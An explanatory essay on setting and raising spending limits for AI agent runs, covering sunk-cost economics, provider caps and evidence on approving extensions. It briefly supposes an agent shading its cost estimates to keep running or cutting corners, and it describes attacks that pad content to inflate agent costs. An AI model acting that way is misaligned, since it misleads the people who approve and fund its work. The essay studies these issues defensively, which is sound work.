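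The economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for the situation of firms that expected the state to cover their losses and so gave little attention to profit. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) presents a model of why the rescuer finds it so hard to refuse.

An entrepreneur asks a bank to fund a project that needs one unit of capital in each period. A good project pays off after one period, and a poor one takes two. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after lending the first unit.

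Suppose a poor project costs two units and returns 1.5 when completed. The bank would never knowingly start it. But once the bank has spent the first unit, lending one more brings back 1.5, so it lends again. The same holds for any return between one and two. Entrepreneurs with poor projects can predict this, and they gain personally from completing a project, for instance in reputation, so they apply for the first loan. They would not apply if the bank could commit itself to refusing the second.

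An agent's operator can end up in the bank's position. A task that is worth $20 and costs $25 to complete isn't worth starting. But once a run has spent $15 on it, finishing is worthwhile, because the operator gets a $20 result for another $10.

In the model, a bank's refusal to refinance a project is believable if the bank has no more capital. The entrepreneur then needs a second lender, who can't observe how carefully the first one monitored the project. The first lender must share the return with the second, so it has less reason to monitor, and the finished project is worth less. If this brings the return below one unit, nobody refinances the project. An operator can get a similar effect by letting only someone who isn't closely involved in the run edit the ceiling. That person will find it easier to refuse an increase, but will know less about whether to refuse.

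Refusing all refinancing can also discourage good projects that take longer. Dewatripont and Maskin model this by adding projects that take two periods and return more than two units, and they assume that after one period the bank can't tell these from poor ones. If lenders never refinance, capable entrepreneurs choose quick projects with modest returns instead. Any project still unfinished after one period is then poor, so the lenders' policy looks correct. This outcome is possible even when nearly all the entrepreneurs are capable.

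The same thing could happen under a $4 ceiling. If people learn to give agents only small tasks, most of the runs that reach $4 will be hopeless, and $4 will look about right in the records. This is another reason to run an occasional sample with a much higher limit.

#### The agent and the person who launches it

The part of the argument about money already spent applies unchanged to agents, because it depends only on what the rest of the task will cost and what the result is worth, no matter who is paying.

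The deterrence argument doesn't apply to AI agents. It relies on an entrepreneur who chooses the project, gains from finishing it and loses if the bank stops funding it. An agent usually works on the task it receives and earns nothing from finishing. Information about its budget may change its behaviour, but a strict ceiling won't stop it from accepting a poor task.

A fixed ceiling can deter people from launching agents carelessly. A developer gets the finished feature while her employer pays for the tokens. If she expects every increase to be approved, she has less reason to write a careful description, split up a large task or consider whether an agent suits it. A developer who pays for her own runs doesn't have this incentive to be careless. Smékal's 30% is a rough guide to what a thin description can cost, but it doesn't measure how often generous budgets lead people to write one.

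The deterrent may be weak even for people. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the threat of termination deters an entrepreneur only if termination would leave her worse off than never applying. Launching an agent may take a minute, and the developer may lose nothing if the run is stopped, so she may try doubtful tasks whatever the ceiling is.

A limit on each person's total spending gives them more reason to be careful, because a failed run uses up money they could have spent on another. In Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, John Campbell says his marketing agency, Roast, gives each employee a set number of tokens, which he believes makes people think about what to use them for. He noticed that some had stopped using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software might do better. This is only one manager's impression, but it is consistent with the idea that individual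 limits make people more careful.

For a single operator who launches and pays for the runs, a fixed ceiling is useful mainly because it sets a known maximum loss. Such an operator gains little by refusing an increase that is clearly worthwhile. The case for refusing even clearly worthwhile increases is stronger in a large organisation, where the people who launch runs don't pay for them and may come to expect a higher limit whenever a run reaches its ceiling.

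### Softening the stop

An abrupt stop can leave a file half edited or lose findings the agent hasn't written down. Operators can reduce this damage without raising the ceiling.

One option is to tell the model how much of its budget is left. Anthropic's task budgets, a beta feature on some of its models, add a countdown of remaining tokens to the conversation so that the model can pace itself and finish with a summary or progress report. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may exceed it to complete an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. The operator therefore still needs an enforced limit, and Anthropic recommends using its cap on the length of each reply. That cap applies to one request at a time, so limiting the whole run also requires a counter in the harness.

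The countdown counts each piece of the model's reasoning, writing and tool results once, but the provider charges for the history again every time the harness resends it, which happens at every step. The run in the earlier cost table adds 1,800 tokens per step, so its first 50 steps would take about 90,000 tokens off the countdown, while the provider charges for 3.2 million tokens of input. To have that run wrap up before a $4 ceiling, the operator could set a task budget of 100,000 tokens, which would run out at about step 55, with spending at roughly $3.25.

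Anthropic warns that if a task budget is too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, the model may decline the task, shrink its scope or stop early with a partial result. This false stop happens well before the ceiling, and the harness won't record it as a budget stop. The model's token countdown resets to the full amount after compaction unless the harness passes on the remaining figure. Only the model can see the countdown, so the operator has to keep a separate count.

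Saving the files and conversation preserves work that may be usable later. But if people routinely resume stopped runs with a new budget, the effective ceiling is higher than the stated one. In the 100-run example, giving each stopped run a second $4 produces the same result as an $8 ceiling. Starting again from nothing is usually worse than resuming, because with Smékal's typical spread, a task that normally costs $8 would finish for under $4 only about once in a hundred attempts.

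Another option is to switch to a cheaper model at the limit. Cloudflare's gateway blocks further requests by default, but the operator can route them to a fallback model instead, so that an engineer's work isn't interrupted. The limit then caps spending on the expensive model, but not total spending. A run stuck in a loop can continue at a lower price, so the fallback needs its own limit. Switching also adds an immediate cost, because a cache built for one model generally can't serve another. If the run in the cost table switched at step 64, the new model would have to read about 133,000 tokens of history at its full input price.

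How much all this helps depends on what an unfinished task is worth. A security review that covered 40 of 60 files is useful, but half of a database migration may be worse than none. Partial results can also change which ceiling is best. In the example, the $4 ceiling stops 15 runs and the $10 ceiling stops 10. If each stopped run left something worth more than $4 on average, the $4 ceiling would become the better choice. But ten of those 15 runs are hopeless, and their partial results may not be worth that much.

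### Caps on a month's use or a person's day

Cloud providers offer spending caps that cover more than a single run. In *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, Nambi (2026) announced a public preview of monthly spend caps, each covering one service within one project. Administrators get emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap, and at 100% Google blocks further billable use of the service. Google doesn't delete any data, but it keeps charging fees the customer has already committed to.

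For AI services, the block starts within minutes after spending reaches the cap, whereas ordinary billing data can take hours to appear. Agents can still spend during those minutes, so the cap can back up a limit in the harness but can't replace it. The cap also blocks every run that uses the service, including runs about to finish. One runaway run early in the month could use up the money that all the others needed.

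Google's block stays in place until someone lifts it by hand, but an impatient administrator can do that with a single click. Docker requires editing a file instead, which takes a little more effort.

Cloudflare's spend limits, in open beta since June 2026, can cover a day, week or month. Each can apply to a model, a provider, or a label such as a user, team or application. The gateway accepts the labels the operator's software sends without checking them, so a mislabelled request counts against the wrong budget. A separate closed beta takes the identity from the company's login system. It can also give each agent a named identity, which lets the operator restrict one agent without affecting the rest.

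Some companies limit their employees instead. Gurman reports in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that Apple cut the daily AI allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 and is considering $100 for some teams. Many groups outside engineering already have a $100 cap. Employees who need more can ask senior leadership for an exemption. The report relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the change, and Apple declined to comment.

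The savings are unclear. Some employees told Gurman that few people had been using the full $300, in which case lowering the cap to $200 would have changed little. Zhu and colleagues recorded an average cost of about $1 per request, so $200 would pay for almost 200 requests a day. Apple's engineers may use agents differently, but a $200 cap probably affects mainly the heaviest users.

Apple's cap applies to each person, not each run. An engineer could spend the $200 on 50 runs at $4 each or lose all of it to one runaway run. The cap could also stop a promising run because earlier work that day was expensive. To prevent these problems, a company also needs a ceiling on each run and a daily allowance high enough that ordinary work doesn't reach it. The American media agency PMG has a way to check whether its allowance is high enough. According to Digiday, staff who hit its $50 daily limit more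 than once may get a larger budget or advice on using other models.

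## Judging whether more budget will finish the task

An operator who allows increases has to decide, for each run that reaches its limit, whether more budget is likely to pay off. The approver needs three estimates: the chance *p* that the run will finish under the new limit, the value *V* that finishing would add, and the expected further cost *C*. An increase is worth granting if

*p* × *V* > *C*.

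As in the earlier bank example, what the run has already spent doesn't count.

In the 100-run example, 15 runs are unfinished at $4. Five of them would finish at $8 and ten never would. If the approver can't tell them apart, raising the limit to $10 for all 15 costs another $80, or $5.33 a run. A one-in-three chance of a $20 result is worth $6.67, so the increase gains $1.33 a run. Any increase beyond $10 would be wasted, because only the ten runs that will never finish are left.

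An operator with good records can calculate *p*. If *F*(*x*) is the share of past runs that finished for *x* dollars or less, a run that is unfinished at limit *L* has this chance of finishing by a higher limit *M*:

*p* = (*F*(*M*) − *F*(*L*)) / (1 − *F*(*L*)).

For *L* = $4 and *M* = $10, that is (0.90 − 0.85) / 0.15, or one in three.

The size of the increase also matters. No run in the example finishes between $4 and $6, so an approver who considers only the next $2 would refuse it. An increase to $8 costs $4 a run and gains $2.67, the best result available. *Principles of Metareasoning* (Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, 1991) describes the general problem. It treats computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the loss from the time taken. Judging one small computation at a time can undervalue a series that helps only at the end. An approver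 should therefore compare several possible new limits, including one large enough to finish the task.

### Money already spent

People find it hard to leave past spending out of such decisions. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students split research money between divisions of an imaginary company. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it more money than students who had taken over someone else's choice. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, describes a theatre that gave randomly chosen buyers a discount on season tickets. Buyers who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than those who got the discount.

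An approver who launched a run and has already extended it once is in much the same position as Staw's students, though these experiments did not involve AI agents.

Past spending is still evidence about *p*. In the example, a new run has a 90% chance of finishing eventually. The chance falls to 67% for a run still unfinished after $1, 33% after $3 and zero after $8. An approver can lower the estimate of success because the run has already spent $4, but shouldn't treat that $4 as a loss that the next $4 might recover.

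### Asking the agent

The agent seems a natural source for these estimates because it has seen the whole run. Lin and colleagues tested five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models worked on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that need several searches, software issues from SWE-bench, and the simulated warehouse. Each model completed 64 runs on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other three environments.

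In the replays, the model saw its history and how much of the budget it had used at every step except the last, or at a sample of steps for SWE-bench. Each time, it had to either give a range for the budget it still needed or say that it could no longer finish within the budget.

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models tended to underestimate what remained. On SWE-bench, the true figure fell within the predicted range 44% of the time for the best model and 6.5% for the worst. The models also predicted failure late. In failed runs, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

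Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a finished task is worth. With a $10 ceiling, the 100-run example spends $100 on hopeless runs, so the rule would save $28 to $64. It would also lose 1.6 to 4.2 finished tasks, which at $20 each are worth $32 to $84. When results are worth much more than runs cost, it is better to treat "impossible" as a reason to look at the run than to stop it automatically.

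The models were also judging whether the task was impossible within the existing budget, while an approver needs to know whether a larger budget would be enough. An agent that has spent $3.90 of $4 and needs another 50 cents could correctly declare the task impossible and still be an excellent candidate for an increase. An approver should instead ask for an estimate under the proposed new limit.

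Replay can't show how an agent would answer if it knew that the answer decided its budget. In these tests the run was already over, so nothing depended on the reply. In a live run, an agent that says the task is impossible gets stopped, while one that says it needs another dollar may get it. A model trained to complete tasks might lean towards answers that keep the run going. It might also cut corners to stay within its own estimate. The replay experiment doesn't test for either effect. Lin and colleagues chose replay because asking during the run uses tokens, and they left live estimation to future work.

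Training can improve the estimates, at least on a familiar task. A small model's accuracy at judging feasibility in Sokoban rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on examples. But trained estimators kept only 17–36% of their score when moved to a different task. Operators would probably have to train and test an estimator on their own kind of work.

### How much larger budgets help

Measurements over many tasks give a better starting point for *p* than an agent's opinion of its own run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models token budgets well beyond the usual ones and recorded when each attempt first reached its best score. They work mainly at UK AISI. The gains from the extra budget, averaged over the models, were:

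| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

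The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is tiny for someone deciding whether to approve more budget. If a third of attempts were still unsolved at 16 million tokens, raising the limit to 30 million would solve fewer than one in a hundred of those. The FrontierMath figure is much larger but uncertain, because it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models.

How much a larger budget helps depends as much on the starting budget as on the kind of task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on software tasks from two benchmarks, but that performance on the same benchmarks barely improved beyond their usual budgets. An approver therefore needs to know the agent's current budget as well as the kind of task.

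Success rates on cybersecurity tasks level off at much larger budgets. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks needed a budget of 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so returns still diminished, because going from 20 to 40 million tokens takes twice as many extra tokens as going from 10 to 20 million. In a longer test that simulates an attack on a whole network, AISI used up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably still improve beyond that.

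To choose a budget for its tests, AISI suggests looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks this figure fell as the budget grew, then rose again as more of the extra spending went to attempts that would fail anyway. The lowest point is useful for judging how cheaply a model can do a task, but not for deciding when to stop granting increases. In the 100-run example, cost per success is $1.86 at a $2 ceiling, $2.06 at $4 and $2.83 at $10, yet the $2 ceiling has the lowest net value. The approver needs to know the cost of each *additional* success. Raising the ceiling from $4 to $10 adds $80 in spending and completes five more tasks, at $16 each, which is worth paying for a $20 result.

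Everyday runs will often gain less from a larger budget than these evaluations suggest. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted an attempt as solved if any submission was right. In half of the attempts on the five benchmarks in the table, they also told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. An operator without an answer key can't give an agent that feedback, and may not know which of several answers to keep.

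An operator who changes models should also measure the curve again, because newer models generally made better use of large budgets. According to AISI, gains appear strongest where agents can check their own work, for example by running code. An approver can often run the same checks.

### Checking progress without relying on the agent

An approver can check what has changed since the run last reached a limit. The harness can collect most of this evidence without asking the agent.

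| Evidence | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests newly passed | Run a protected copy of the tests on the saved files | The agent may have written code that only satisfies the tests |
| Repeated calls | Look for the same tool, input and result in recent steps | Waiting for a slow build can look the same |
| Unchanged files | Compare the files with those saved at the last limit | Diagnosis may change no files, and changed files may be no better |
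| Cost per completed subtask | Divide recent spending by the number of subtasks that passed a check | Subtasks differ in size, and the agent may do the easy ones first |

Recent spending is a better guide to the remaining cost than the average for the whole run. Suppose an agent has completed 8 of 12 subtasks for $4. At the average of 50 cents each, the other four would cost $2. But if the last $2 completed only one subtask, the remaining four would cost $8 at that rate. On the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues found that extending past spending in a straight line was often about as accurate as the models' own cost estimates. This method requires knowing how much work is left, which was easy there because the number of turns was fixed.

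An imperfect check can still be valuable. Suppose a check at $4 identifies five of the ten hopeless runs in the example, and the approver refuses to extend them. Extending the other ten runs to $10 costs $50 and returns $100, for a gain of $50, compared with $20 from extending all 15. If the check also rejects one of the five good runs, the gain falls to $34. If it rejects two, the gain is $18, slightly worse than extending all 15.

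Checks this accurate may not exist early in a run. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded attempts at software issues and tried to predict success from the first part of each attempt, using counts of actions such as edits and tests, the text of the opening steps, and a small language model trained for this. The main measure was how often a successful attempt scored higher than a failed attempt at the same task, with 50% being chance.

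After 20,000 tokens, every method scored about 50%. By then, 88% of the attempts in the largest dataset had run tests and 33% had edited code. At 60,000 tokens, the score in that dataset had risen only to 56%. Most of these measures describe activity, and an agent that is editing and testing code won't necessarily finish the task. A protected set of tests might do better because it measures results.

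The success rate of other attempts at the same task ranked attempts across different tasks with 97% accuracy, compared with about 56–62% for features of the issue's written description. For a recurring job, such as a weekly dependency update, an approver should first find out how often the agent has finished it before. New tasks don't have that record, so the approver has to rely more on checks of the current run.

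Microsoft has built some of these checks into TokenOps, a system that wraps an agent's calls to models and tools and counts them against one budget for the run. If the same action and result keep repeating, a "progress guard" adds a correction to the agent's instructions and halts the run only if the repetition continues. A separate step limit catches long loops. At about 80% of the budget, another rule switches to a cheaper model or shortens the prompt. Fixed code makes all these decisions, rather than the model being controlled.

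In 27 trials, average cost fell from 6.8 cents without controls to 1.4 cents with them, and the number of runs that succeeded within the spending cap rose from 18 to 26. A run that solved the task but went over the cap counted against the uncontrolled version, so cheaper runs alone could have produced much of the difference, and the result doesn't show that the corrections improved the agents' work. Microsoft hasn't yet measured how often TokenOps's halts are justified, and says that TokenOps doesn't assess whether the spending was worth it. An approver could use its log as evidence of a loop, but would still have to estimate *p* and *V*.

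### When someone else inflates the apparent need

Outsiders can also deliberately make a run need more budget if they control web pages, documents or error messages that the agent reads. Padding in any of these makes every later call more expensive, because the harness resends the history each time. False errors can set off repeated retries. The agent may then sincerely report that the task needs more money, and the harness's figures will support that report.

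Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounded Autonomy* that such an attack succeeds even if the agent eventually finishes, because the extra cost is the harm. An approver who extends every run that seems close to finishing could therefore pay for the attack several times. It helps to check what used the budget before granting an increase. One enormous tool result, or a series of errors from a single outside service, is a reason to investigate first.

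Chen and colleagues' defence ties the budget to verified progress:

1. Before the run, the operator's software fixes a list of subtasks, the order in which they depend on each other, and a completion test for each that the agent can't see. The agent can't add subtasks.
2. A subtask becomes available only when the software has verified the earlier ones against the application's own records, for example by checking that an order really has changed. The agent's statement that it has finished doesn't count.
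3. The subtask then receives a single token allowance. Retrying it, restarting it or giving it a new name doesn't renew the allowance.
4. The software holds back a fixed share of the total budget for recovery. If a subtask runs out, gets into a loop or meets a temporary fault, it can draw on this pool, but the pool never refills and the number of recovery attempts for the whole run is fixed.

A subtask's token allowance is (1 + *ε*) × max(*Y*, *q*), where *ε* is a safety margin. *Y* is an estimate of the tokens the subtask needs, set towards the high end of what attack-free runs needed, and *q* is the most tokens its first call could use. What the agent reads during earlier subtasks cannot raise *Y*, but it can affect *q* if it gets into the first call, so the software limits how much text passes from one subtask to the next.

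The researchers compared this system with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but none of the controls, on simulated customer-service work. Without an attack, both versions completed 76% of tasks using the model Qwen3.8-Flash, with almost identical token use. Under the heaviest version of each attack, the results were:

| Attack | Tokens without controls | Tokens with controls | Success without controls | Success with controls |
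| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulky content in several results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The controls produced the largest saving when a single tool result was oversized. The uncontrolled agent used 912,800 tokens in that case, and the controls cut this by 77% while lowering the success rate by three points. When bulky content was repeated, the controls saved 23% of the tokens but lowered the success rate by 14 points, which would be a poor trade wherever finished tasks are worth much more than tokens.

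Across all attack strengths, the controlled agent completed 55–64% of tasks with the recovery pool, a small, fixed reserve for use after an interruption, and only 21–31% without it. Refusing any further budget after an interruption would therefore have left many tasks unfinished that the agent could still complete. The runs used less than 40% of the reserve.

This approach suits work with known steps and records to check against. Somebody has to write the subtasks and completion tests in advance, which is reasonable for processing refunds but much harder for finding an unfamiliar bug. Chen and colleagues also simulated the attacks, with fixed patterns and strengths, so the results don't show how well the system would handle an attacker who adapts to it.

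### Continuing, restarting or narrowing the task

Even if an increase passes the rule, the money may be better spent another way. Abandoning the run and starting again, for example, makes sense if the first attempt went wrong by bad luck, but not if the task itself is the problem.

Raising the limit from $4 to $10 for the 15 unfinished runs gains $1.33 a run. If the tasks are hard, fresh attempts with a $10 limit have the same one-in-three chance of finishing as continued runs, but they cost an average of $9.33 and lose $2.67 each. If the first attempts were merely unlucky, fresh ones should do as well as the original 100 runs and gain $15.45 each. Restarting is better if bad luck explains more than about 22% of the unfinished runs.

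Srinivasan and colleagues found that attempts at the same issue usually share the same outcome, which suggests that the task is more often the problem than the particular attempt. They also used recorded attempts to test restarting. Their policy stopped attempts at 20,000 tokens if their predicted chance of success was low, and replaced each with another attempt at the same issue, under a combined cap of 75,000 tokens. Letting every attempt continue solved more issues in all four combinations of model and harness. The gap was 4.6 points in the largest dataset and 8 points at its widest. In 216 of 224 variations of the test, continuing solved more issues and used fewer tokens on average.

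This is good evidence against restarting early. It is weaker evidence about a run that has used its whole budget, because such a run may be less likely to finish the task than one stopped at 20,000 tokens. The study also counted each message only once, so it left out the savings from a fresh run's shorter history.

A restart can reuse work from the abandoned attempt. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that starts a new conversation but offers the agent the earlier edits, which it may use or ignore. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the share of solved issues from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits reached 66.8%. That result used a sensitive alarm, with a target of 25% false alarms. At a stricter target of 10%, the method gained 3 to 4 points across three models but used 20–37% more tokens. Because it uses more tokens to solve more issues, the approver has to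 judge it by the same rule as any other budget increase.

Narrowing the task changes all three estimates. Suppose the approver asks only for the part of a feature that customers need this week. That part is worth $8, and the approver judges that the agent has an 80% chance of finishing it for $2. The expected gain is $4.40, compared with $1.33 for extending the whole task. The approver should state the smaller goal and change the completion check to match, or the agent may continue with the original task. Narrowing doesn't work when the parts are useless on their own.

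The approver can also give the rest of the task to a person. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, assumes that on most current tasks extra spending stops helping an agent sooner than it stops helping a human. If so, a person eventually becomes the better investment. However, the average extension in the example costs $5.33, which pays for only about five minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour. That is enough to supply a missing password or settle an ambiguous instruction, but not to take over the work.

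## Asking a person to approve each increase

An approver can only make these judgements if the run waits for an answer. When a person has to approve each increase, reaching a limit should set off this procedure:

1. The harness stops sending new model calls, for sub-agents as well as the main agent, and lets calls in progress finish.
2. It saves the conversation, the files, the state of any open tools and its counts of what the run has used.
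3. It notifies the approver and gives the latest time at which an answer would still help.
4. It presents the request, with the evidence for and against granting it.
5. The approver grants the amount, grants less, narrows the task or refuses.
6. The harness records the answer, then resumes the run from its saved state or closes it and keeps any usable work.

The harness should start this procedure itself, because the agent may never ask. Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes a test in which a coding agent could see how many tokens it had left and could use a tool to request more. It never used the tool in over 5,000 steps. Ramp sells software for managing company spending, so it has an interest in finding that agents can't manage their own budgets, but that interest would not easily explain a count of zero.

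### A ten-cent limit raised to five dollars

Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates pausing an agent and raising its spending limit on Anthropic's hosted agent service. The agent was told to write a brief on companies that sell software for monitoring computer systems, and to keep researching until it was confident the brief was complete. Avilla set the limit at 10 cents so that the run would soon reach it.

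The session paused after running for about 14 seconds and spending 12 cents. The agent had written a script that launched ten web searches. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, so the searches account for about 10 of the 12 cents.

An approver who opened the log at that point would have seen little besides the search queries, because the agent hadn't yet sent a message or started the brief. The queries alone aren't enough to estimate the chance of success. But ten different searches in 14 seconds look more like the start of a normal run whose limit was too low than like a runaway one.

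Avilla first tried to set the limit to one cent. The service rejected this because a new limit must be higher than the amount already spent. An increase from 10 cents to 11 would have failed for the same reason. Avilla then raised the limit to $5.00, and the agent resumed where it had stopped, made dozens more searches, wrote the brief and finished at $1.83.

The run needed about 18 times its first limit. Adding 10 cents at a time would have taken about 17 approvals. Doubling the limit each time would have taken five approvals and ended at $3.20. The single jump to $5.00 needed only one approval, but it allowed another $4.88 of spending when the approver knew almost nothing about the run. Doubling is a reasonable compromise for an unfamiliar task, because the last limit is never much more than twice what the run needs.

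Raising the limit restarts the work immediately, so the approver has to inspect the log and files first. A session at its limit also rejects new instructions, so an approver who wants to narrow the task has to raise the limit and then send an instruction such as "stop researching and write the brief" while the agent is already working. A small first increase limits what the agent can spend before that instruction arrives.

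The approver can also remove the limit, but nobody can then restore it for that session. Removing it to avoid another interruption lets the run spend any amount, so entering a high number is safer. When a program updates the limit, leaving out the budget field keeps the current limit, but setting the field to null permanently removes it.

In Avilla's example, the demonstration code raises the limit as its next action, without anyone reviewing the run. The example is good evidence that the service can pause and resume a run without losing work, but it doesn't test how well people decide whether to raise a limit.

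### What "continue" grants

GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes a similar pause for its Copilot agent. The limit is set in credits worth one cent each and covers model calls, sub-agents and background work such as compaction. When an interactive session reaches the limit, the user can raise it and the agent continues from where it stopped. A run started from a script ends at the limit, since there may be nobody to ask.

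When the credits run out, Copilot sends developers' own software an event containing only a request identifier, the limit and the amount used. The user's answer contains an action and can include a number of extra credits or a new maximum, according to *Session limits*, cljdoc's copy of GitHub's documentation.

The developer therefore has to decide what else the user sees. The same event could produce a detailed request or a box with one button. GitHub's sample code for setting a limit automatically approves every request for permission to act, so the budget prompt may be the only time a person looks at the run.

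GitHub recommends limits above 30 credits because most model calls cost more than 20. An approver who adds only 20 credits may be asked to approve another increase after one more call.

Prompts at a step limit often give the user less control over the size of the increase. An older version of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, stopped after 25 tool calls and let the user resume by typing "continue" or clicking a button. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached* said that each continuation cost as much as the original request. Microsoft's editor VS Code also has a default limit of 25, but it counts requests. VS Code's *AI settings reference* defines the setting as the maximum number of requests the agent can make and doesn't specify how many more a user grants by continuing.

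When a user lets a run continue, the harness can either raise the limit or reset the counter, and this changes what the user sees. Suppose a run has a limit of 25 steps and the user continues three times, adding 25 steps each time. If the harness raises the limit, the display at the next stop reads 100 of 100. If it resets the counter, the display reads 25 of 25 at every stop, and the user can't see that the run has taken 100 steps.

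A reset counter also hides the rising cost. In the run from the earlier cost table, the third grant of 50 steps would cost about $9.49, more than three times as much as the first 50 steps, but the user sees the same prompt each time.

When a user extends a run in Rubino, an open-source agent, the code adds a stated number of steps to the existing limit and keeps the full context. The separate limits on turns and time don't change, so the run can't exceed them however many times the user extends it.

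An early 2025 version of OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, contains a reminder in *agent_controller.py* to click to resume, which was possible only in the web interface. OpenHands now also documents budgets for individual users in an organisation. For example, an administrator can raise a blocked user's budget from $500 to $1,000 with immediate effect. The increase isn't tied to the run that used up the money, and the user can spend the extra $500 on anything, so the administrator needs to judge the person's work as a whole.

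An operator can find out what a continue button grants by setting a limit of five steps, continuing twice and counting the model calls in the provider's records.

### What the approver needs to see

Consider the earlier run that had spent $3.76 of its $4 limit when the harness refused step 62. Suppose an approver had already raised its limit from $2 to $4, and a finished task is worth $20. A useful request could look like this:

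| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Amount used | $3.76 of $4.00 in 61 steps; the next call needs 27.5 cents in reserve |
| Amount asked | A new limit of $8.00 |
| Earlier increases | One, from $2.00 to $4.00 |
| Progress since then | 9 of 14 protected tests pass, up from 6; no repeated calls |
| New worst case | $8.00 in total, or $4.24 more than now |
| Cost of stopping | The feature stays unusable, and a new attempt would spend about $3.76 to get this far |
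| Similar past runs | A third of those unfinished at $4 finished by $8 |
| Agent's own estimate, unchecked | About $1.00 more |

The past record alone justifies granting the increase, because its expected value of $6.67 is more than the $4.24 it could cost. The new test results are a further reason to approve it.

The person can also check the agent's estimate against recent progress. Since the last increase, the agent has spent $1.76 to pass three more tests, or about 59 cents each. At that rate, the remaining five would cost $2.93, almost three times what the agent predicts. The actual cost could be even higher, because later steps cost more and the remaining tests may be harder.

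The total matters as much as the amount requested. Four requests for $4 can each look modest, and an approver who sees only the latest one may not notice that together they add $16. If the harness can overshoot its limit, the worst-case total should include the possible overshoot.

The cost of stopping doesn't include money already spent, but it can include the cost of redoing that work if somebody would later start the task again. The request should also mention any harm from leaving the work half done, such as a partly converted database.

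Agents tend to underestimate how much work remains, so the request should label their estimates clearly and put them last. Ramp Labs found a further reason for caution in another experiment, where six models had to decide whether to extend 100 coding runs that had reached a token limit. Half of the runs would have succeeded with more budget. Each model received the task and a summary of the work so far, including tokens used, files changed, tests run and commands executed, but not the coding agent's assessment of its own work.

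The models were right 49–67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramp then added a short recommendation from "a colleague". Accuracy was 64–100% when the advice was right and 6–52% when it was wrong. Human approvers may be less easily led, but a confident sentence from the agent could have a similar effect on a person in a hurry. The poor results without advice suggest that a list of activity isn't enough to decide on, which is why the example includes test results and the record of similar runs.

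The choices should be worded neutrally, with no button preselected. The evidence for this also comes from a model rather than a person. When Ramp had a coding agent decide whether to approve its own extensions, the agent approved 97% of the time if approval was the default and 79% if the prompt presented both options equally.

The request has to be short, because two minutes of an approver's time at $60 an hour costs $2, almost half of the extra money requested here. The harness can fill in most of the table automatically, and the approver can open the full log if something looks wrong.

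### Whether approvers really decide

An approver can have all this information and still click yes without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many prompts. The evidence comes mainly from permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file.

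Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Their efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. About 62% had either used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off.

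Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the research company changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who didn't. But about 83% approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Another plausible explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. The testers may also not have recognised the danger, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Showing people fewer prompts probably wouldn't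 be enough to make them careful.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing permission prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't risking their own code, although knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful.

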